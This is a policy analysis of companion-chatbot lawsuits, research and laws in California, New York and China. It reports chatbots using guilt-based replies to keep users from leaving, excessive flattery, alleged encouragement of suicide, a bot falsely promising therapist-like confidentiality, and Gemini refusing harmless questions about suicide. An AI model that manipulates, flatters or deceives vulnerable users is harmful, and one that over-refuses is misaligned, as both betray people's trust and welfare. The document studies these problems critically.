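Both accounts could be partly true. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give a harmful answer. Earlier suicidal thoughts may also have made a user more vulnerable to such an answer. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and it need not be the only cause.

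In February 2026 a California court assigned *Raine* and eleven other cases against OpenAI to one judge. Lawyers had described eight of the cases in their request, including five that involved deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of those who died as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A law limited to minors would not have protected the three adults.

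The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). This is weak evidence that harm is increasing, since publicity brings in families who might not otherwise have considered suing. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families lose their strict liability claims and will have to prove that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, which favours OpenAI, although Conway's ruling favours the families.

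OpenAI probably can't rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that OpenAI is itself the publisher of ChatGPT's output.

The newer suits allege a wider range of injuries. One concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental illness. Two adults who filed suits at the same time say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering (Tech Justice Law, 2026). In November a North Carolina couple's suit against Google reached federal court. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports their allegation that Gemini, running on a school-issued laptop, drew their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession". ChatGPT and Gemini are general assistants,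 so a statute that covered only apps sold as companions would not cover the products in any of these cases.

The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly alleging that it called its products safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI intended to make users dependent. The states may have an easier task than the families, because they could show that the company misled parents without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

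### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt. It blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, so the filing is not good evidence that lawsuits ruined the company.

The bankruptcy shows a weakness of relying on lawsuits. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). In such a sale, the buyer generally gets the app and the old claims stay with the bankrupt company. The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $24.7 million in cash as part of a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The cash and Disney's payment come to $44.7 million, less than the company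 owed. A family that had not yet settled might recover little unless an insurer or another defendant, such as Google, could pay.

Users' conversations were also among the assets. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted the court to consider how the company had obtained its data before allowing a sale. Their court filing cited a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

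The deal covers the app, its models and 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale needed approval from the bankruptcy court, which had scheduled a hearing for 3 and 4 December.

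### How many people confide in chatbots

Surveys consistently show that most American teenagers have used a chatbot, but estimates of how many use one as a companion vary. Common Sense Media, which has campaigned for companion laws, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends.

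The Pew Research Center got lower figures when it surveyed 1,458 teenagers that autumn, with 64% using chatbots of any kind and 9% using Character.AI. Since companions are a kind of chatbot, companion users can't outnumber chatbot users, so respondents probably understood the two surveys' questions differently. Common Sense Media described companions broadly, as digital friends or characters to talk to, and some teenagers may have counted a single playful conversation with ChatGPT.

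In a November 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, McBain and colleagues asked 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had used generative AI for advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous. About 13% had, which suggests that millions of young people nationally have done so. Of those who had, 93% found the advice helpful, though that doesn't mean it was good.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same percentage for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so each percentage represents about 1.2 million people a week.

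OpenAI called these initial estimates, and outsiders can't check them because the company holds the conversations. They also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, according to federal surveys, so any service this large will have many users in crisis. The figures do show that many people in danger talk to chatbots, so the quality of the answers matters.

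### How chatbots answer users in crisis

Researchers can test those answers without putting anyone at risk. In a 2025 study, also in *JAMA Network Open*, Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers in trouble and sent 25 chatbots scripted messages about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. General assistants responded appropriately about 83% of the time, compared with 22% for companion chatbots. This is some of the best evidence for a duty to detect a crisis and refer the user to help, such as the 988 lifeline in the United States.

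General assistants also have problems handling questions about suicide. In a 2025 study led by the research organisation RAND, McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 such questions, 100 times each. Clinicians had first rated how risky it would be to answer each one. None of the chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions, but they did not reliably distinguish questions of intermediate risk from low-risk ones. Gemini often declined to answer even harmless factual questions, which could discourage someone from looking for help.

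These tests use short exchanges, while the plaintiffs in *Raine* describe months of conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025), acknowledging that they could become less reliable in long conversations. A chatbot might therefore pass a test of first replies and still respond unsafely to a user who has talked to it every night for weeks. The models in both studies are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

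### Loneliness, dependence and tactics that keep users talking

Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness in the short run. De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that people's loneliness fell about as much after talking to a companion chatbot as after talking to another person. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that 90% of the sample were lonely, far more than among students generally. The students' reports are still the same kind of evidence as the accounts in the lawsuits, so anyone who gives weight to one should give some to the other.

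The benefits are better established for chatbots built for mental health care. In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health problems to a therapy chatbot or a waiting list. Among participants with depression who used the chatbot, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average. Staff monitored the conversations for safety. In England, referrals rose by 15% at mental health services that let patients refer themselves through a chatbot, compared with 6% at similar services without one. Neither chatbot was a companion, but a badly drafted companion law could cover the therapy chatbot.

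Randomised trials have found much less harm from companions than one might expect from the lawsuits. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming. But participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, and people who wanted more social contact tended to see it that way. The overall result could therefore hide harm or benefit among the loneliest users.

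*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a larger trial, conducted with OpenAI, that followed 981 people for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. The voice versions seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Design therefore affected users, but modestly and not always in the direction a legislator might expect.

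The trial's most quoted result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy or light use, so this is only a correlation. Loneliness may be a result of heavy use or a cause of it.

Following people for longer gives slightly better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. But nearly two thirds of the original group had dropped out, and a statistical correction can't fully make up for the missing answers. People whose friendships were already fading for another reason could show the same pattern. Of the 439 people reached again, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether.

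The clearest evidence of harmful design comes from how companion apps respond when users try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues examined six popular apps and found that five used manipulative replies, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that the user would miss something. In experiments with American adults, these replies kept people in the conversation longer, up to 14 times as long by some measures, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This shows that a design can hold users' attention against their wishes, but not that a few more minutes of chat become dependence.

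These trials all studied adults, so the best evidence on loneliness and dependence does not cover teenagers, whom the strictest laws protect. Teenagers may be more easily influenced, as supporters of the laws argue.

### Whether chatbots cause serious harm

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that dependence on a chatbot, or a bad answer from one, leads to serious harm. Suicide usually has several causes, and a transcript showing that a chatbot said something dangerous can't show what would have happened if it had said something else.

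Counting deaths among chatbot users doesn't show whether chatbots affect suicide risk. If 64% of teenagers use chatbots, then about 64 of every 100 teenagers who die by suicide will have used one, even if chatbots make no difference. If chatbots raised the risk for a small group and lowered it for another, national suicide figures might not change. Researchers can't run a trial to find out either, because no ethics board would let them assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage suicide.

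Researchers would learn more from studying sudden changes to products than from another survey of heavy users. For example, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats in November 2025, and researchers could compare those users with teenagers who never used the app. The comparison would be imperfect, since some of those users would have moved to another chatbot.

Nobody has shown that companion chatbots increase suicide overall, which is a fair criticism of the laws, but supporters can answer that not every rule needs such proof. Giving a crisis line number to a user who says they want to die places almost no burden on anyone, and evidence that many chatbots respond badly is reason enough to require it. Banning minors from a feature needs stronger evidence, because the ban also removes whatever comfort the feature gave them. By that standard, the research supports the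 2025 suicide protocols much better than the broader 2026 restrictions, except for bans on plainly harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm.

### Whether law can change the design

Chatbots' bad answers are not inevitable, because companies can change how the models behave. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. That October it reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote and scored the test itself. It also chose hard cases, so 9% is not the failure rate for ordinary users.

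It is less clear that a statute will produce the right change. Most improvements so far came after lawsuits and publicity, and New York's first companion law is only 13 months old. Some required changes may do little. Participants in the Replika trial knew they were talking to software, and some still came to see it as humanlike, so a reminder that no human is replying may not stop a user from becoming attached. A rule against manipulative goodbyes has better support, because De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of the tactic itself and one of the six apps they examined already operated without it.

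## What counts as a companion chatbot, and duties to every user

Whether a companion law covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini depends on how legislators defined a companion. California's definition depends mainly on what a chatbot can do, while New York's depends mainly on what its makers designed it to do. Both states impose modest general duties, mainly disclosure and referral to crisis services. China's rules, in force since July 2026, also require operators to guard against emotional dependence and to contact someone close to a user in danger.

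### The two definitions

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that "provides adaptive, human-like responses to user ...", which excludes a bot that only gives fixed answers from a menu. The system must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features, such as a name and a personality, and by keeping up a relationship over several conversations.

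Because of the word "capable", an operator can't avoid the law by saying it meant the chatbot for something else. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that unless an exemption applies, a chatbot's purpose does not decide whether it is a companion. The word "including" makes it less clear whether a companion needs both human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship, or whether these are only examples. Before Newsom signed the bill, the law firm Crowell warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that plaintiffs might argue that either feature was enough. A court would have good reason to require both, since almost every modern chatbot has a human-like manner.

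New York's law covers a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" with a user. According to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), the system must do this by:

- remembering past conversations and the user's preferences, to personalise the exchange and keep the user engaged;
- asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt and that go beyond a direct response;
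- keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

New York's definition joins its three items with "and", so a chatbot must do all three to count as a companion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition slightly broader because it mentions neither memory nor unprompted questions. The difference could be larger, because an operator could apparently take a romance app outside New York's law by stopping the character from asking unprompted questions about feelings, even if it still remembered past conversations and regularly professed its love.

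Both states exclude customer service bots and tools for a company's own staff, but they differ on productivity tools. California excludes a bot "used only for" productivity, technical help and similar purposes. New York excludes a system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so an occasional personal conversation would not bring it under the law. Only California excludes game characters that can talk only about the game, and stand-alone voice devices, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to stir a user's emotions.

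### Four products

| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Romance app | Covered | Covered if the character asks unprompted emotional questions |
| General assistant that remembers a user who confides in it | Probably covered | Uncertain |
| Game character | Excluded only if it can't talk about anything else | Usually outside the definition |
| Therapy app with open conversation | Probably covered | Probably covered |

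General assistants matter most because so many people use them. Under California's law, a general assistant can probably meet a user's social needs, and its operator can't say that people use it "only" for productivity. In New York, the operator would argue that it designed and marketed the product mainly as a tool. That describes a programming assistant fairly, but it is less accurate for a chatbot also advertised for recipes, jokes and personal advice. The second item on New York's list, asking unprompted emotional questions, could decide whether the law covers a general assistant. An assistant arguably does this if it remembers a user's job interview and asks the next day whether they felt nervous.

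A game character loses California's exclusion if it can discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or hold a conversation about anything outside the game. To keep the exclusion, a studio that connects a character such as an innkeeper to a general-purpose model must prevent players from getting it to discuss other subjects, which is hard to guarantee. A character that loses the exclusion is a companion only if it also meets the general definition. New York has no exclusion for games, but few game characters ask about the player's own life.

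A therapy app closely fits New York's list, because a good therapist remembers the patient, asks about feelings and talks about personal matters. In California, its operator could argue that the app treats a condition rather than meeting a social need, though for many patients it would do both. Neither state excludes health care, but that should do little harm because any responsible therapy app already needs a plan for users in crisis.

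### Who the operator is

In California, the operator is whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. If a start-up buys access to a developer's model and builds a romance app on it, the start-up is the operator because it offers the app to the public. If the developer also offers its own assistant directly to consumers, it is the operator of that product and must meet the duties itself. On a site where users write their own characters, the operator is the company that runs the site, since it provides the platform.

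New York's law defines an operator as anyone who "operates for or provides an AI companion to a user", including an affiliate or owner that does so. The better reading is that the developer doesn't operate the romance app, because the law defines an AI model as one component of an information system, while the companion is the whole system, including the memory and personality that the start-up added. A lawyer might still argue that the developer operates the app because its servers generate every reply.

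This division leaves the start-up responsible for a model it doesn't control. If the developer updates Model A and the new version handles talk of suicide worse, the start-up has to notice and correct the problem. China's rules raise a similar difficulty. Dong and Wang (2026) criticise them for not making clear who is regulated, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. An American version could require the developer to test how its model responds to users in crisis and give business customers the results.

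### Duties to users of any age

California's SB 243 requires an operator to disclose that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, so an app that clearly labels every character as AI may need no separate notice. New York requires a notice in every case. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires the operator to tell the user, in speech or writing, that the user is not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. SB 243 requires similar reminders only for minors, but operators must tell all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

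Both states prohibit operators from providing a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol. New York's protocol must include reasonable efforts to detect and address a user's expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a notice that refers the user to a service such as the 988 lifeline. California's protocol mainly covers what the chatbot generates. It must provide for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", including a referral when the user expresses such thoughts.

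SB 243 doesn't separately require operators to detect a crisis, but they can't refer a user whose distress they have missed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes the protocols as meant to "detect, remove, and respond". SB 243's phrase about preventing content is more troublesome because, read literally, it could lead an operator to make the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, even with a bereaved parent or someone asking how to help a friend. Legislators could have avoided this by limiting the ban to content that encourages or assists self-harm.

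California operators must also publish details of the protocol on their websites. From 1 July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports. Each report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the operator's protocols, with no information that identifies users. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the act does not define.

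The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If one app reports 10,000 and another of the same size reports 1,000, the second may have fewer users in distress, or it may be failing to detect most of them. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, and to undergo regular independent audits. The figure for how often the chatbot raised the subject would have been the most useful, since several families allege that a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts.

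SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces SB 243's rules for minors but keeps the definition and these general duties, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

### One conversation in two states

Suppose a 34-year-old woman opens a romance app at 9 p.m. on 10 December 2026. The app labels its characters as AI, and her character often asks how she is feeling, so both laws cover the app.

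A user in New York sees a notice that she is not talking to a human, but a user in California may not see one, because the label already makes that clear.

At 10.30 she writes that everyone would be better off without her. A filter that looks for the word "suicide" would miss this message. New York's Attorney General could argue that relying on such a filter is not a reasonable effort when the model behind the character could easily have detected the meaning. California's duty depends on whether she has "expressed" suicidal ideation, and a cautious operator would assume that she has.

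At 11 she writes that she wants to die. In both California and New York, the app must now refer her to a crisis service. California also requires the operator to have a protocol to keep the character from replying with content that promotes suicide, such as a promise that they will be together after her death. New York requires the operator to make reasonable efforts to "address" what she said, which probably rules out such a reply too, but the law specifies only the referral.

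She ignores the number and keeps talking. Neither law requires the app to end the conversation, bring in a person or contact anyone. In New York, the app still has to remind her at midnight, three hours after the first notice, that she is not communicating with a human, because the law has no exception for a user in crisis.

In California, the operator counts the referral in its 2026 total and includes it in the report due in 2027. New York does not require the operator to report anything.

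### China's rules on dependence and intervention

China's Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation (2026), the Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are excluded as long as they don't involve such interaction. A general assistant could therefore be covered when it acts as a confidant, whatever its maker calls it.

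The largest difference from the American laws concerns dependence. Providers may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service, or flatter users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage the users' real relationships. When users show signs of dependence, the provider must conspicuously remind them that the replies come from AI. Providers must also give every user a time reminder after each two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties the time reminder to signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules contains no such condition.

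A provider must also end the conversation promptly when the user asks to leave, and may not prolong it to keep them there. This rule directly addresses the manipulative tactics companion apps use when users say goodbye. The general duties in SB 243 do not directly address these tactics, although the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) describes the bill as an answer to the "emotional manipulation risks" of companion chatbots.

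The December 2025 draft would have required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly raised self-harm, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly joining an exchange the user thought was private could make things worse. The final rules don't include this requirement. They require the provider to produce calming replies and encourage an extremely distressed user to seek help. If the user's life or health is clearly in danger, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details it collects at registration.

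If the woman in the example had used a Chinese app, she would have received the time reminder at 11 p.m., and the provider would have had to call her emergency contact. The call could save her life if the contact is a sister who lives nearby, but it could put her in more danger if the contact is an abusive husband, and the Measures contain no exception for that case. Some users will avoid the subject once they know that the provider may report them to their families.

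Xin (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compared the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws. Xin calls the American approach a procedural defence, which lets adults decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself. The comparison holds for adults, but the newest American laws for minors also regulate how a chatbot behaves.

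China's rules also have political aims that would be unacceptable in the United States. The article that forbids encouraging suicide also forbids content that departs from "socialist core values". The maximum fine is only about $30,000, even when someone is hurt, though regulators can order a service to close.

ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew customisable agents before the Measures took effect, Quartz (2026) reported. People had used such tools to make romantic partners and unlicensed therapists, but also study tutors, so the withdrawal probably removed harmless agents too. In Shanghai, regulators said a wider campaign against AI abuses had removed more than 14,000 user-built companions that broke the rules, according to Maynard. These removals show that China can quickly change what is on the market, but not whether users became less dependent or merely moved to other apps.

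### Whether reminders and referrals help

A first disclosure is easy to defend. Some users may mistake the chatbot for a person, particularly if it uses a realistic voice or insists that it is human, and they can't make a sensible choice without knowing what they are talking to.

The case for repeated reminders is much weaker. Most users of a romance app already know it is software, and the Replika trial suggested that people can know this and still see a chatbot as humanlike. People also learn to dismiss notices they see every day. A reminder could even do harm, because someone who has just confided a wish to die may take "you are not communicating with a human" as confirmation that nobody is listening.

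In a New York State Senate memorandum, Senator Gonzalez defended the law as a way to protect vulnerable users from relying on digital companionship instead of support from real people they can trust. A reminder would serve that aim better if it suggested calling a friend, which New York's wording allows. Legislators could also let operators postpone the reminder during a crisis. Operators could test the wording by randomly assigning users different reminders and comparing how long they stay and how they feel a week later.

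The case for referral is stronger, given how badly companion chatbots did in tests with scripted crisis messages. But a referral can't make up for dangerous replies that follow it, so California's duty to control those replies probably matters more than the notice.

### False alarms and surveillance

Detecting a crisis is difficult because so few users are in one. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, an app with a million weekly users would have 1,500 such users. Suppose its operator can choose between a sensitive detector setting that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, and a strict setting that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.05%.

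| Setting | At risk and flagged | At risk and missed | Flagged by mistake | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Strict | 900 | 600 | 499 | 64% |

With the sensitive setting, nearly nine in ten alarms are false. That is acceptable if an alarm only puts a phone number on the screen, which the user can ignore, but it would be a serious problem if the operator called the emergency contacts of almost 10,000 people who were in no danger. An operator could therefore use the sensitive setting for referrals and the strict one for anything more intrusive. The American laws suit this approach because referral is the only response they specify for adults.

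The main privacy risk of detection is the record it leaves. A list of users who have expressed suicidal thoughts would interest insurers, employers and opposing lawyers in a divorce, and the Character.AI bankruptcy showed that users' conversations can become assets for sale. Privacy advocates can also object that software examines every message for signs of mental illness, but this is less of an added intrusion than it seems, because the app already has to process every message to answer it.

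SB 243 keeps identifying information out of the state reports, but neither it nor New York's companion law limits how long an operator may keep a crisis flag or how else the operator may use it. China's Measures are stricter, at least towards companies. They generally bar providers from giving conversations to third parties without consent or training models on sensitive personal information in them without separate consent. American legislators could adopt similar limits and require operators to delete crisis flags once they have served their purpose.

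### How wide the definition should be

Companies complain that California's definition could cover ordinary assistants and websites with a friendly chatbot, but this is a weak objection to SB 243's general duties. A company whose chatbot talks freely with the public should have a plan for when someone mentions suicide, even if the company doesn't consider the chatbot a companion. The duties require a notice in some cases, a protocol, a web page and a yearly report. Clearer wording would still help, because the private right to sue makes mistakes about borderline chatbots more expensive.

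New York's definition, by contrast, is too narrow for the crisis protocol. It excludes assistants that never ask an unprompted question, but a lonely person can confide in one and be in just as much danger as the user of a romance app. The definition does suit the three-hour reminder, which makes little sense for someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday.

Legislators could use different definitions for different duties. They could require a crisis protocol for any chatbot that holds open-ended conversations with the public, and limit the reminders and any rules on dependence to products that simulate a relationship. A general assistant would then have to respond safely to a suicidal user, but it wouldn't have to interrupt other users with a reminder every three hours.

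## Extra duties where users are minors

California's SB 243 mainly gives minors extra warnings. When an operator knows that a user is under 18, it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial and, at least every three hours, remind the user of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

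The laws that California and New York enacted in autumn 2026 push operators to find out which users are minors, because an operator that never asks about age may know of very few. They also change how the chatbot may treat minors, since a reminder every three hours doesn't affect what the chatbot says between reminders.

An earlier and blunter California bill, *AB 1064* (2025), would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. A persistent user can get almost any language model to do that at least once. Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that it might unintentionally bar minors from these products altogether.

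### New York's twelve unsafe features

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Hochul signed in October, applies to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This definition is far wider than the state's general definition of a companion and clearly covers ChatGPT and Gemini. Customer service bots and tools for research or technical help are exempt only if they can't discuss anything else. Systems that a business uses internally are also exempt.

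From 1 January 2027, operators may not give minors a chatbot with design features that:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character;
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
- present replies as its own opinions or as emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response;
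- use personal or health information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago;
- deceive minors about its being a machine without feelings;
- simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in other ways that the Attorney General identifies by regulation;
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful use or abuse of drugs or alcohol;
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults;
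- put keeping the user engaged ahead of its safety guardrails;
- produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Few people defend a chatbot that promotes self-harm or tells a child to keep secrets. The bans on opinions, flattery and relationships are harder to apply because they also cover some ordinary conversation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

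The ban on using older personal information could make a chatbot less safe. If a 15-year-old tells an assistant on Monday that she has a peanut allergy, the assistant may not use that information when she asks for a biscuit recipe on Wednesday. The law makes no exception for safety, so the same applies if she said on Monday that she wanted to die. LaCasse reported that Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health. But the law's text bans only using the information, so the operator can apparently still keep it.

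New York also sets no standard of reasonable effort. A feature is unsafe if it generates a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. Because language models choose their words partly at random, no operator can promise that a model will never say "I love that idea" to a 14-year-old. An operator would argue that the law prohibits design features and that one sentence is not a feature. The Attorney General can write regulations, which would be a good way to settle the question.

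### Checking age in New York

An operator may offer the forbidden features only if it doesn't know the user is a minor and has used a permitted method to determine that the user isn't one. The law firm Fox Rothschild points out that the law uses the term "actual knowledge" but in effect requires operators to check users' ages. If an adult refuses the check, the operator must provide the minors' version. An operator that gives everyone that version doesn't need to check anyone.

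The Attorney General may set detailed rules on age checks. Until such rules apply, an operator must use a reasonable method that guards against evasion. It may take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must also offer more than one method, and one of them must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. For example, another company could check a passport and tell the operator only that the user is over 18. LaCasse reported that one method must work without government identification, which omits the second option.

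Operators may use the information they collect to determine a user's age only for that purpose, and must delete it immediately after the attempt unless another law requires them to keep it. The Attorney General must run a website where the public can report suspected violations. Reports should help with enforcement because officials can't see private conversations, although parents often can't see them either.

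### California's default settings and audits

California's SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, relies more on settings that parents control. By default, the text in CalMatters (2026) turns off memory of past conversations and push notifications for minors, and limits them to one hour per session and two hours a day with one operator's chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. For 16- and 17-year-olds, an operator may leave memory on if it has effective controls against the risks.

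The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards minors. Many resemble New York's, but California words them more narrowly. The chatbot may praise a child, for example, as long as the praise isn't excessive and "disproportionate to the context". It may not simulate romantic interest, discourage breaks, ask for purchases to keep the relationship going or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. Information needed for the child's safety doesn't count as memory, so an assistant in California could use what the girl said on Monday about wanting to die.

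If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher reported that operators would have to alert parents, but the act does not require this, and it forbids notifying a parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. This is a better rule than China's, which has no exception for an abusive contact.

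Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children, document the results and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. An early draft required an assessment every year, but the final act ties it to changes in the product, which makes more sense for software that changes every few weeks. The operator can keep the assessment private and publish only a child safety policy that describes the protections in general terms.

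An independent auditor must then check compliance by 1 January 2029, every two years afterwards, and before any modification that the operator's assessment shows would increase the risk. The operator sends a summary to the Attorney General and publishes a shorter one. This audit has an advantage over the one Illinois requires of frontier developers, because the auditor checks the company against the statute's list of protections and not only against its own promises.

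But operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't need an audit until 2032. Character.AI, whose buyer bid about $32 million, would almost certainly be exempt. Companion apps did much worse than general assistants in tests with scripted crisis messages, so California will first audit the companies that probably need it least. The exemption addresses a complaint about cost. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023*, an analysis of a closely related bill, records the American Innovators Network's argument that the bill would burden start-ups disproportionately. A cheaper audit for small companies would have addressed this better than a five-year exemption.

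The act also appears to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors in 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy, it removes SB 243's rules for known minors without a delayed start date, so the removal should take effect on 1 January. Most of the new protections begin on 1 July. Until then, operators in California will still need a crisis protocol, but apparently won't have to give minors the old break reminders or the new time limits.

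### A kind tutor, a character that missed you and a reminder

Some legislators would prefer a general rule to a list. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would ban features designed to foster emotional dependence, compulsive use and addiction in minors, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026). Deciding which features are designed to do this is much harder than agreeing with the aim.

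A maths tutor chatbot might tell a 12-year-old boy, "You stuck with that problem, well done. Fractions worried you last week." He may come to depend on this encouragement, but it isn't designed to make him dependent, and a good human teacher would say the same. A ban on fostering dependence should allow it. California probably would too, since the praise fits what he did, provided the operator can justify the tutor's memory. In New York, the second sentence is a problem because it uses a personal matter from an earlier session, and even "I'm your tutor" may imply a professional relationship. The tutor is exempt only if it counts as a research or technical tool and can't talk about anything else. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York business group's memorandum on an earlier draft, warned that the bill would cover educational tools, and the final text does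 not fully resolve that problem.

A character that greets a girl with "I missed you" is an easier case. It claims an emotion it doesn't have to make her feel responsible for being away. Both states prohibit that claim, whether or not she becomes dependent. New York's wording goes further and also prohibits a chatbot from presenting itself as a fictional human. An innkeeper in a fantasy game or a simulated Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson would break the rule if a general-purpose model generated the replies, although neither is likely to make a child dependent.

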